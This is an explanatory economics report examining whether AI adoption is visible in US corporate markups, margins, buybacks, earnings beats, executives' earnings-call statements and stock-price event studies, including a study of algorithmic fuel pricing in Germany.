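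Estimated markups can rise because a cost moves from production to overhead. Suppose a company spends $70 of every $100 in sales on production, then replaces $5 of production labour with $5 of software that its accountants book as overhead. Its total costs and prices stay the same, but its estimated markup rises from 1.21 to 1.31. Spending on AI could easily cause this kind of shift. When the economist James Traina counted overheads as part of the variable input, most of the long-run rise in estimated markups disappeared. De Loecker and colleagues answer that overheads rose only from 15% to 21% of total cost, too little to account for the higher markups, and that profits rose as well. They also find a steep rise in markups when they treat overhead as a separate input. The dispute is partly about whether spending on things like marketing varies with sales or is a fixed cost.

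Another objection is that accounts record revenue, not physical output. A company with pricing power has to lower its price to sell more, so 1% more input raises its revenue by less than its output. At the most profitable price, the percentage increase in revenue equals θ divided by the markup. That is also the input's share of revenue, so an economist who used the revenue increase in place of θ would calculate a markup of 1 for every company, whatever its true markup. *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (Steve Bond and three co-authors, 2021) sets out this problem. *The hitchhiker's guide to markup estimation* (De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti, 2026) uses simulations and data that include prices to show that accounts can still reveal trends in markups and differences between companies, but not the average level.

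The most damaging criticism concerns which companies are in the sample. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) report in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* that the original article's code dropped 27% of the observations, a restriction the article did not mention. Most of the missing observations belonged to companies that did not report overheads separately, a group that has at times included Ford, Delta and UPS. When they restored the missing observations, the rise in markups came almost entirely from finance and insurance. The database counts a lender's interest income as sales but usually leaves its interest expense out of the cost of goods sold. Calculated this way, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 2,130% in 2016.

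De Loecker and his co-authors replied that small pharmaceutical companies with costs but hardly any sales distorted the new result. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole pharmaceutical industry and got nearly the same answer. That seems a strong reply, since an economy-wide rise should still appear with one industry left out.

*Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the markup as a residual, so any error in the data or the model ends up in it. The review collects the American estimates below, except the one by Benkard and his co-authors.

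| Estimate | Period | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Loecker and colleagues | 1980–2016 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| Traina, production costs only | 1950–2016 | 1.19 | 1.45 |
| Traina, production costs and overheads | 1950–2016 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Benkard and colleagues, without finance | mid-1980s–2016 | just under 1.30 | about 1.35 |
| Demirer, manufacturing, standard technology | 1961–2018 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
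| Demirer, manufacturing, technology that makes labour more productive | 1961–2018 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

The economist Mert Demirer's two estimates are the most relevant to AI. When he allows for technology that makes labour more productive, most of the apparent increase in markups disappears. An economist who applied the standard model to a period of rapid AI adoption could therefore mistake productivity gains for pricing power. All of these series end by 2018, so they cannot show what happened to markups in 2025.

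Both sides of the argument agree that sales have shifted towards companies with high markups. *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a later review by De Loecker and Eeckhout, attributes much of the rise in the average markup to this shift. Benkard and his co-authors find that markups inside existing companies fell on average. The average margin can therefore rise for decades while the typical company gains no pricing power.

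### When AI sets the price

Companies can also use AI to raise prices. In 2017, software that sets prices with machine learning became widely available to German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins, meaning here the gap between the retail and wholesale price of a litre.

German stations must report every price change in real time, so the researchers had a complete price history from 2016 to 2018, but they had to infer which stations used the software. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four habits changed within four weeks.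 About 20% of stations met that test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. A station with an ambitious manager, for example, might buy it and also earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for a decision at the brand's headquarters. Headquarters may subsidise the software everywhere, which makes a station more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to its manager or local market.

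| Stations | Change in margin after adoption |
| --- | --- |
| All adopters, on average | about +15% |
| Adopters with no local competitor | no significant change |
| Markets of two or three stations where only some adopted | no increase |
| Markets of two or three stations where all adopted | almost +40% |

Weaker competition is the likelier explanation for the wider margins, because stations without competitors did not gain, and they should have if the software worked by forecasting demand better. In an earlier draft, Assad and colleagues (2021) reported that margins in two-station markets rose by an average of 3.2 cents a litre, starting only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Adopters in these markets became quicker to match a competitor's price cut but no quicker to match an increase. The software may have learned that a station that cuts its price under these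 conditions gains almost no customers.

These stations sold the same fuel from the same pumps, and drivers paid more for it. A survey would count the stations as AI adopters, and AI did widen their margins, but they didn't produce anything more. So even solid proof that AI raised a company's margin doesn't show that the company became more productive.

The study has weak points. Its result depends on how the researchers identified adopters. The draft identified them by three habits instead of four and estimated an average increase of 9%. A headquarters that introduced the software may also have changed its pricing policy in other ways. And few markets let competitors see each other's prices as easily as the German petrol market does.

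Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a laboratory experiment, found only limited evidence that an optional pricing algorithm helped participants to collude. Participants often overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, though the researchers add that real companies may be keener to adopt software that they believe will raise profits. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that when online sellers use algorithms both to set prices and to bid for advertising, prices may be lower than under ordinary competition if shoppers find it hard to compare products. In the United States, tenants and other plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, alleging that it helped landlords to coordinate.

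Software companies have also raised prices while adding AI features. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft raised the price of its personal Microsoft 365 subscription by 30% in January 2025, its first increase ever, and that Intuit raised the price of its QuickBooks accounting software by 45% that August. Goldman Sachs noted that official inflation figures count these increases in full, with no allowance for the new features. If customers find the features useful, the statistics understate the growth in the companies' output, but if customers ignore them, margins have widened only because the companies charge more for the same product.

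### Slower pay and AI layoffs

When pay grows more slowly than prices, margins widen even if nobody works any differently. Average hourly pay in the United States grew by 3.4% in the year to May 2026, according to TKer, but prices rose faster than many incomes. Goldman Sachs found that real income per worker, excluding government transfers, had fallen by 0.6% over the past year, a rate of decline rarely seen outside a recession (reported in Fortune, 2026).

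In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income that the economy generates. The International Business Times reported in December, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Apart from differences in measurement, the labour share is:

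labour share = (hourly pay ÷ price level) ÷ output per hour

Suppose the labour share starts at 51%. If output per hour rises by 2.8% and hourly pay only keeps up with prices, the share falls to 49.6%. It also falls to 49.6% if output per hour stands still and hourly pay falls 2.7% behind prices. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming did rise by 2.8% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, so productivity growth probably accounts for some of the actual decline. The labour share doesn't show how much of that growth came from AI.

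Gross domestic income also includes depreciation and taxes such as tariffs, so the labour share can fall when companies wear out more equipment or pay more in tariffs, even if profits do not rise. Pressure from shareholders may also reduce it. A Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study linked each additional percentage point of concentrated institutional ownership in a company to a 0.17% smaller payroll.

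Companies have blamed AI for relatively few layoffs, although such layoffs look like more direct evidence. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, equal to 0.3% of the 1.69 million layoffs by American employers in April 2026. If all 208,000 people had worked for S&P 500 companies at a cost of $150,000 a year each, and nobody had replaced them, the saving would be about $31 billion a year, or 0.15% of the index's annual revenue of roughly $21 trillion. A count of layoffs misses what companies save by hiring fewer people.

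The AI label on a layoff may also be wrong. An executive cutting staff because of weak sales might prefer to talk about AI. *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes how Ronnie Walker of Goldman Sachs analyzed third-quarter earnings calls. Companies attributed just over 15% of the layoffs they discussed to AI. Those that talked about AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others, which gives the label some support. But Walker found no relationship between exposure to AI and what happened to jobs across the whole economy.

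Companies that talked most about tariffs had also cut job openings disproportionately, and some planned to offset the cost of tariffs by hiring less or investing in AI. At such a company, AI may be a response to cost pressure rather than the reason for the cuts. Layoffs can also widen a margin temporarily without making anyone more efficient. If a software company lays off the team building next year's product, its costs fall immediately, while sales of this year's product continue.

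### Interest and tax

Lower interest and tax can also widen the net margin. If they fall from 50% to 30% of a company's operating profit, net profit rises by 40% with no change in its operations.

In *End of an Era* (2023), the Federal Reserve economist Smolyansky calculated that lower interest expenses and corporate tax rates "mechanically explain" over 40% of the real growth in US corporate profits from 1989 to 2019. An earlier Smolyansky paper, *The coming long-run slowdown in corporate profit growth and stock returns* (2022), attributed a third of two decades' profit growth at non-financial S&P 500 companies to the same causes. The calculation is an accounting one and doesn't allow for the possibility that lower rates also changed how much companies invested or how hard they competed.

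Smolyansky expected no further boost from interest and tax rates because they could not keep falling. Interest rates have since risen, so cheaper borrowing is unlikely to explain the records of 2026. The pandemic recovery is a clearer case. The San Francisco Fed's *Are Markups Driving the Ups and Downs of Inflation?* attributes much of that period's rise in profits to lower business taxes, government subsidies and lower interest payments, and concludes that profits are an imperfect measure of pricing power.

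Congress changed corporate taxes again in July 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act kept the federal rate at 21% but let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. If a company buys a $100 machine that will last five years, it deducts $100 from its taxable income at once and pays $21 less tax that year. In its published accounts, it deducts only $20 a year. Accountants record the tax it will have to pay later as a cost now, so the reported tax charge falls by only $4.20.

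The act therefore leaves more cash in companies that are building data centres but does little to raise their reported net margins. It does raise after-tax profits in the national accounts, which count the tax that companies owe for the year. This delay in paying tax probably explains some of the record share of GDP that after-tax profits reached in 2026. The act lowered reported profit at a few companies, including Meta, which took a one-time tax charge in 2025 because of it.

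Households got tax cuts too. Goldman Sachs economists expected consumers to receive an extra $100 billion in refunds in the first half of 2026, according to Fox Business' *US economy expected to grow faster in 2026 despite stagnant job market* (2025). By Kalecki's identity, a larger government deficit raises profits by the same amount unless another term offsets it. If households spent all of the extra refunds on American goods, profits would rise by up to $100 billion, about 2% of a year's after-tax total, without any company becoming more efficient.

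### Tariffs and oil

Higher costs can narrow margins and hide gains from AI. In October 2025, S&P Global estimated that about 9,000 companies around the world would face $907 billion in extra costs that year, including tariffs. It expected them to pass $592 billion on to consumers and absorb the other $315 billion, according to Fortune's *S&P analysis of 9,000 companies worldwide finds the real cost of tariffs* (2025). If the manufacturer with the $100 product faces $5 of extra cost and passes on two-thirds of it, its margin falls from 13% to 11%. Even if it passed on the whole $5, its margin would fall to 12.4%, because the same $13 of profit would be a smaller share of a higher price.

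The war with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf oil reaches the rest of the world, raised energy prices in 2026. American petrol cost $4.42 a gallon in early June, close to a four-year high. The higher prices widened oil producers' margins.

Manufacturers bought extra stock in the spring because they feared shortages and further price rises. If a company raises its prices along with the cost of materials, its margin widens until it has used up the stock it bought at the old cost.

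The shock narrowed margins at companies that use a lot of fuel. Suppose a delivery company has revenue of $100 million and spends $15 million on fuel and $75 million on everything else, which leaves a margin of 10%. The price of fuel rises by 25%. In the same year, the company adopts an AI system that plans better routes and cuts its fuel use by 10%. Its fuel bill rises to $16.9 million and its margin falls to 8.1%. Without the AI system, the margin would have fallen to 6.3%.

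## What do earnings beats, buybacks and earnings calls show?

News coverage of a company's results usually leads with earnings per share (EPS), which depends on three quantities:

EPS = revenue × net margin ÷ number of shares

AI could plausibly raise a company's revenue or widen its margin, but it does not change the number of shares, which the company can reduce by buying them back whenever it has the cash.

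### Buybacks

In a buyback, a company buys its own shares and retires them. Suppose a company has a profit of 1,000 and 100 shares, so its earnings per share (EPS) is 10. If it retires 4 shares, EPS rises to 1,000 ÷ 96, or 10.42, even though the company hasn't sold more or lowered its production costs.

But the company loses the interest on the cash it spends. If each share costs 250, the buyback uses 1,000 of cash that was earning 3% a year after tax, so the company gives up 30 of interest a year.

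| | Before | After the buyback | After the buyback, counting lost interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Net profit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 970 |
| Shares | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| EPS | 10.00 | 10.42 | 10.10 |
| Net margin | 10% | 10% | 9.7% |

EPS still rises, but by 1% instead of 4.2%. If the cash had been earning 4% after tax, profit would have fallen to 960 and EPS would have stayed at 10. A buyback raises EPS only if the after-tax return on the cash is lower than EPS divided by the share price. In this example, that ratio is 10 ÷ 250, or 4%. The same rule applies to a company that borrows the money, with the after-tax interest rate in place of the return on cash.

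Buybacks can raise EPS, but they can't explain wider margins, because they don't change the operating margin and slightly narrow the net margin.

Companies in the S&P 500 spent a record $1.02 trillion buying back their own shares in the 12 months to September 2025, 11.1% more than in the previous 12 months, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025). They set the quarterly record, $293.5 billion, in the first three months of 2025, and the smaller number of shares helped EPS growth, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q1 2025 Buybacks Set Quarterly Record at $293 Billion* (2025). In the first four months of 2026, companies in the index announced plans to buy another $665 billion, the most ever at that point in a year, according to figures from the research firm Birinyi Associates reported by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Birinyi expected $1.55 trillion of authorisations for the whole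 year, but an authorisation only permits a company to buy, so actual purchases may be much lower. Worldwide, companies bought back $572 billion of shares in the second quarter of 2026, up 26.8% from a year earlier, and technology companies overtook financial ones as the biggest buyers, according to Investment Week's *Global share buybacks jump 26.8% to $572bn as technology overtakes financials* (2026).

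The federal tax on buybacks can be used to estimate how much they add to the index's EPS. Companies pay 1% of their net buybacks, meaning purchases minus any new shares they issue, for example to pay staff. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculated that the tax cost 0.40% of the index's operating earnings over the year to September 2025, so net buybacks were about 40% of those earnings. If the average share price was 25 times a year's earnings, companies retired about 40% ÷ 25, or 1.6%, of their shares. That would raise EPS by about 1.6%, before subtracting any interest lost on the cash spent.

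Buybacks explain only a small part of the earnings growth in 2026. In AllianceBernstein's breakdown of the 24% growth that analysts expected in July, buybacks and everything else besides revenue and wider operating margins contribute less than 2.4 points.

They can matter far more at a single company. In the third quarter of 2026, the EPS of S&P Global, the ratings and data company, rose by 26%, but a gain on a disposal added about $0.47 a share (Pham, 2026, *S&P Global (SPGI) Q3 2026 Earnings*). S&P Global's own adjusted EPS, which excludes that gain, rose by 9%, from $4.20 to $4.58. About half of that rise came from the company having 4.2% fewer shares than a year before. The figures imply that adjusted net profit grew by roughly 4.5% while revenue grew by 6.8%, so the adjusted net margin narrowed even though adjusted EPS rose.

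The effect of buybacks on EPS also accumulates. A company that retires 4% of its shares every year for five years raises its EPS by 23% even if profit stays flat, ignoring the interest lost on the cash it spends. Issuing shares has the opposite effect, so EPS can fall while profit rises at a company that issues shares to pay for data centres. Strategists at Citigroup warned in November that the largest builders of data centres were spending their cash and taking on debt, and that new share issues could push earnings forecasts down.

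Companies also time buybacks to reach a target. In *Stock Repurchases as an Earnings Management Device* (2006), Paul Hribar, Nicole Thorne Jenkins and Bruce Johnson calculated what each company's EPS would have been without its buyback. They found a disproportionate number of EPS-raising buybacks among companies that would otherwise have missed analysts' forecasts. In the invented example, if analysts had forecast 10.05, the company would have missed the forecast by 0.05 without the buyback and beaten it by 0.05 with it.

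Companies about to miss an earnings forecast may differ from the rest in other ways, so *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (2016), by Heitor Almeida, Vyacheslav Fos and Mathias Kronlund, looks only at companies very close to the forecast. A company that would have missed by a cent without a buyback should be much like one that would have beaten the forecast by a cent. Yet the companies that would have just missed were sharply more likely to make a buyback that raised EPS. These companies also went on to cut employment and investment.

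That last result is relevant to 2026 accounts, even though its data predate generative AI. A company that cuts staff to fund buybacks that help it reach a forecast will report higher EPS and a smaller workforce, and so will a company where AI does some of the work. Investors can't distinguish the two from EPS and headcount alone.

### Why most companies beat the forecast

An earnings beat occurs when a company reports earnings per share above the average of analysts' forecasts. If those forecasts were unbiased, roughly half of companies would beat them in a typical quarter, but over the past ten years 77% have.

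Companies beat earnings forecasts mainly because the forecasts tend to fall as the results approach. Suppose that in January analysts expect a company to earn $2.00 a share, against $1.95 the year before. Its managers hint that conditions are difficult, and the average forecast falls to $1.85. The company then reports $1.90. It has beaten the forecast by 2.7%, even though its earnings are 2.6% lower than a year ago and 5% lower than analysts first expected.

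Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki documented this pattern in *The Walk-Down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004). Analysts started out too optimistic and then lowered their estimates to a level that companies could beat. The pattern was strongest when the company or its insiders sold shares after the results, which is when a good reaction from investors is worth the most to them. Analysts have a reason to cooperate because they depend on managers for information.

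Forecasts don't fall every year. Between February and September 2026, analysts raised their forecast of the S&P 500's third-quarter margin, and most companies still beat the forecasts. Analysts may have been slow to catch up with the boom, or companies may still have guided them a little too low in the final weeks.

FactSet's running count for that quarter shows how stable the beat rate is:

| | Companies that had reported | Beat on EPS | Beat on revenue | Total earnings above forecast by |
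| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 October | 9% | 84% | 67% | 2.6% |
| 23 October | 24% | 83% | 66% | 2.1% |
| 6 November | 88% | 84% | | 2.7% |
| Five-year average | | 78% | 70% | 7.5% |
| Ten-year average | | 77% | 68% | 8% |

The October figures come from EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Earnings Beat Rate Tops Historical Averages, but Surprise Margins Lag* (2026) and its follow-up, *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026). The November figures come from MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

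The 84% beat rate early in the season came from 9% of the index, or about 45 companies. Of these, 38 beat their forecasts, compared with 35 at the usual rate, a difference well within the range of chance. By November, about 440 companies had reported, and about 27 more than usual had beaten their forecasts. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, but it is still only the difference between 84% and a normal 78%.

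The beat rate has also barely changed as AI has spread. It averaged 78% over the past five years and 77% over the past ten, so it was about 76% in the first five of those ten years, when generative AI was not in commercial use.

The number of beats rose, but their size fell. Companies exceeded forecasts by 2.7% in total, which would be the smallest figure since the fourth quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Beats are a poor measure of AI use, because the beat rate would imply that AI was spreading unusually fast in the autumn of 2026, while the size of the beats would imply that its contribution had fallen to its level of four years earlier, and neither is plausible. MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026) reports a more ordinary explanation from Citigroup's strategists, that the strong surprises of the past year were mostly over.

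A beat is a forecast error:

beat = reported EPS − forecast EPS

Suppose AI adds $0.10 to a company's EPS. If analysts expected that, it is already in their forecast and the company doesn't beat it. If they expected $0.15, the company misses by $0.05, even though AI has made it more profitable. And if oil prices jump after analysts finish their estimates, an oil company can beat its forecast without doing anything differently. Energy was the largest source of surprises in the third quarter, according to MarketWatch, and chipmakers had some of the biggest. These surprises came from the war with Iran and demand for computing power, which also widened the index's margin. Unrealised gains on shares can also produce beats, as they did for Alphabet and Amazon in the second quarter.

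The share of companies that beat forecasts is also a poor guide to total profit. By 16 October, 84% of the companies that had reported had beaten their forecasts, yet expected growth in the index's earnings had slipped over the week from 29.4% to 29%. One large company's miss can outweigh many small beats, and so can cuts to the forecasts for companies that haven't reported yet. Between 30 September and 16 October, cuts to health care estimates lowered expected growth the most.

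The share of companies that beat EPS estimates is about 17 percentage points higher than the share that beat revenue estimates. Managers have more control over EPS than over revenue, since they can buy back shares, postpone spending or change the timing of a one-off cost. Efficiency gains from AI would also raise EPS without raising revenue, so the gap could reflect either or both. But the gap averaged 9 points over the last ten years, most of which predate generative AI.

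Earnings beats could still be evidence about AI if companies that use it heavily kept beating forecasts by more than similar companies that don't. That would suggest analysts were underestimating AI's effect on profit. Once they adjusted their forecasts, the pattern would fade, even if AI kept adding as much to profit as before.

### What executives say about AI

Each quarter, the managers of a listed company present its results on a conference call and answer analysts' questions. These calls can be more informative than margins and EPS because an executive can say directly that AI saved money, and how much, but few do.

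Few S&P 500 companies quantify AI's effect on their earnings, according to Goldman Sachs's counts. On calls for the fourth quarter of 2025, a record 70% discussed AI and 54% discussed it in connection with productivity and efficiency, but only 10% quantified its effect on a particular task and 1% quantified its effect on earnings, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*. *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026) reports similar shares for the second quarter of 2026, when 11% quantified a gain in a specific use such as coding or customer support, and 2%, the same share as in the first quarter, quantified an effect on earnings.

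Two per cent of the index is about ten companies, close to the 12 that DeBusschere and colleagues counted separately for the first quarter.

The companies that gave numbers for particular tasks reported a median productivity gain of around 30%, mainly in customer support and software development. A real gain of that size can still be hard to see in a company's profit margin. If a company spends 2% of its revenue on customer support staff and each of them handles 30% more queries an hour, it needs 23% fewer hours (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3) to do the same work. It saves 0.46% of revenue if it cuts all of those hours, but nothing if it keeps the staff and answers customers faster. Goldman puts the cost of running AI models at under 0.5% of revenue across the index, so AI costs could offset much of the saving.

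Goldman also found that second-quarter earnings rose by 17% at the median company that quantified a productivity gain, compared with 14% at the others, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (2026). Goldman's strategists called the difference small and statistically insignificant.

This is weak evidence that AI does nothing for earnings, because the comparison could not have detected an effect as small as the 0.4 points that Goldman expects AI to add to earnings growth in 2026. About 55 companies quantified a gain. Suppose growth rates vary across companies with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is probably too low for quarterly earnings. The difference in average growth between those 55 companies and the other 445 would then have a standard error of about 4 points, and it would need to reach 8 or 9 points before a statistician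 would normally rule out chance. To detect a 0.4-point effect, the group that quantified a gain would need more than 20,000 companies.

The two groups are also a poor proxy for companies that use AI and companies that don't. A company with a good result has more reason to measure and mention it, which exaggerates the difference between the groups. Many of the companies that gave no number also use AI, which makes the difference smaller.

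The number of companies that quantify gains may also lag behind changes in AI use. In the Ramp AI Index, a measure of business spending, monthly AI spending per employee rose between January and July 2026 from $5 to $12 at the median company and from $240 to $650 at the top tenth of companies. The share of S&P 500 companies that quantified an effect on earnings stayed at 2% from the first quarter to the second. But $12 a month is roughly the price of a cheap software subscription, so perhaps the median company had little to report.

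### Nineteen sentences in twenty are about the future

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) covers far more companies. Serdar Ozkan, Aakash Kalyani and Nicholas Sullivan analysed about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls by 5,198 American companies from 2000 to 2025. They extracted every sentence with a word such as "productive" or "efficiency", and the sentences on either side. They used Qwen3-3B, a small open-source language model, to classify each passage by whether it concerned AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the speaker meant the past, present or future. They also used it to discard false matches, such as "productive meeting", which left about 911,000 sentences.

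The share of these sentences that mention AI was close to zero before ChatGPT. It rose quickly in 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached about 15% by the end of 2025. The vocabulary also changed from "generative AI" to "using AI" and "AI tools", which suggests that more speakers had AI in use.

But about 95% of the productivity sentences that mention AI refer to future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of the others. The pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025. If 15% of productivity sentences at the end of 2025 mentioned AI and 5% of those described the past or present, then fewer than one in a hundred described something AI had already done.

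The 95% figure depends on how well a small model can judge tense, which is difficult in business English. An executive who says "we'll keep seeing the savings from our AI tools" is describing both current and future savings. Misclassifying such sentences would hide some realised gains, but the same error affects the other productivity sentences, so it is unlikely to explain the whole 20-point difference. The transcripts also stop at the end of 2025, before the steep rise in AI spending in 2026.

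Speakers described productivity as increasing in 95% of the sentences about AI, compared with 75% of the others, and almost nobody described AI as making a company less productive. Some AI projects must have failed or slowed people down, but executives evidently don't discuss them with shareholders.

### Why executives might overstate or understate

Executives have an incentive to talk up AI because investors reward companies that seem to be ahead. AI also sounds better than weak demand as an explanation, as it does for layoffs. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives American companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as they identify them as forecasts and warn of the risks. It doesn't protect false claims about last quarter. An executive who says that AI will transform the business therefore takes less legal risk than one who says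 that it saved $40 million. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways that they did not.

This can explain why productivity talk in general leans towards the future, but not why talk about AI does so by an extra 20 points. The simplest explanation for that difference is that most of the gains from AI hadn't happened yet.

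Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about real gains. A company that announces a large saving invites its customers to ask for a discount and its competitors to copy the method. Staff may take the announcement as a warning of layoffs. Once a company gives a number, it also has to repeat and defend it every quarter.

Companies often don't know how much AI has added to their earnings. Goldman's analysts noted, according to Sherwood News, that many companies grouped AI with broader automation and productivity programmes, which made its separate effect hard to identify. A bank that replaces its old software, moves to the cloud and adds an AI assistant in the same year may know what the whole programme saved but not how much of the saving came from AI. Even a company that gives a number may be making a generous guess. Only two companies, S&P Global and the cleaning and water treatment company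 Ecolab, newly quantified an effect on earnings in the fourth-quarter calls, which is too few to show whether such estimates are reliable. Confidential surveys remove some of the incentive to impress shareholders, but the effect is still hard to measure.

Companies' silence is still some evidence, because if AI had added a full percentage point to the margins of most large companies, many of their executives would presumably have said so. Only 2% of S&P 500 companies quantified an effect on earnings. If half of the companies with a gain that large disclosed it, about 4% of the index had one. If only one in ten disclosed it, the figure would be 20%, which would still leave four out of five companies without such a gain by the middle of 2026. Smaller gains could be much more common, since a company that has saved a tenth of a percentage point has little reason to mention it.

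## What do stock price moves show about the use of AI?

A share price depends on the profit that investors expect over many years and on how they value that profit, so it can move a long way while nobody's use of AI changes. Investors can react to AI news within minutes. In January 2025, Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model.

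### The arithmetic of a share price

A share entitles its owner to future dividends. Investors pay less for a dividend that arrives later, because they could earn a return on the money in the meantime and because the dividend may never come. The annual return they require is the discount rate, r. If next year's dividend is D and it grows at a rate g every year after that, then:

price = D ÷ (1 + r) + D(1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)² + D(1 + g)² ÷ (1 + r)³ + …

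Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r). As long as r is larger than g, the terms shrink and add up to:

price = D ÷ (r − g)

A share whose $5 dividend grows by 4% a year is worth 5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04), or $125, at a discount rate of 8%. If investors accept 7.5% instead, it is worth 5 ÷ (0.075 − 0.04), or about $143. The price rises by 14% with no change in the business. It would rise by the same amount if the discount rate stayed at 8% and investors came to expect growth of 4.5%, so the price alone can't show which happened.

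Most of the stock's value comes from dividends far in the future. In the example, next year's dividend supplies only $4.63 of the $125, and the first ten dividends together supply about $39. Suppose investors start to believe that AI will make every dividend 10% larger from the sixth year on. Those later dividends account for 83% of the price, so the price rises at once by 8.3%, to about $135, five years before AI has added anything. When the larger dividends arrive on schedule, the price doesn't jump again, because it already reflects them.

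### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a price move came from a particular piece of news. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a window, the days over which investors learned the news. A short window lets in less unrelated news but may miss a slow reaction.
2. Estimate the return that the share would have earned anyway. The usual formula is α + β × the market's return, where β is how strongly the share moves with the market and α is its average return apart from that. Both come from earlier months of trading.
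3. Subtract the expected return from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return, and the daily differences add up to the cumulative abnormal return.
4. Compare that total with the share's ordinary fluctuations.

If a share has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero, and the market falls by 1%, its expected return is −1.2%. If the share rises by 2% instead, its abnormal return is 3.2%.

Averaging over many companies matters because share prices are volatile. If a company's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% a day, the total over ten days has a standard deviation of about 6.3%, so a 5% gain could easily be chance. Averaging over 100 companies would reduce the standard deviation to 0.6% if their fluctuations were unrelated. Shares in the same industry tend to move together, so the actual reduction is smaller.

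The method assumes that nothing else important to these shares happened in the window. Statistics can't establish that, so someone has to read the news from that period.

### Share prices after ChatGPT's release

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) is an event study of the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) extended it under the same title. Nobody had a record of which companies were using generative AI at the time, so the researchers measured exposure, the share of a company's work that the technology could in principle speed up.

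The researchers took 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations from O*NET, a US database of job descriptions. They asked an OpenAI model whether a worker with tools like ChatGPT could do each task in half the time at the same quality, either in the chat window or with extra software built around the model. They then averaged the task results into a score for each occupation, and used millions of public employee profiles to estimate the mix of occupations at each listed company. The average score across 2,518 companies was 35%, according to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the work, *Generative AI and Firm Values*. IBM scored near the top.

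The researchers sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and compared the most exposed group with the least exposed. Over the two weeks to 14 December, the most exposed companies returned 0.44% a day more, or almost 5% in total. No clear gap had been opening before the release, and the gap that opened after it did not close. In the paper's 2023 version, the gap had passed 9% by the end of March. It also appeared within industries and remained when the researchers left out the technology sector, so it wasn't just the result of investors buying companies that sell AI.

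The gap measures a change in what investors expected, not in use, since hardly any large company could have reorganised its work around ChatGPT in two weeks. Professional analysts' forecasts changed in a similar way. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, notes that analysts raised their earnings forecasts for exposed companies but not their sales forecasts, as they would if they expected lower costs but no extra customers. The expected gain was also modest. If a 5% higher value meant 5% more profit from then on, a 10% profit margin would rise to 10.5%.

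Other news also came out during the window. On the day of ChatGPT's release, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, signalled smaller increases in interest rates, and the S&P 500 rose by 3.1%. An inflation report and a rate decision came on the last two days of the window. News about interest rates affects the share prices of some kinds of company more than others, even after an adjustment for the market as a whole. When the researchers allowed for five standard risk factors, the gap shrank to 0.35% a day, which is still sizeable.

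According to the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), Schubert told a conference that the share prices of exposed companies rose again when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A second rise makes coincidence less likely, but GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when share prices were volatile.

### Nvidia and the price of a cheap model

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning, and DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of the price of o1-preview, an early version of o1, for the same amount of text. Nvidia's shares barely reacted for several days, then fell by 17% on Monday 27 January. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* described this as the largest one-day loss of market value for any company on Wall Street.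 By then DeepSeek's assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

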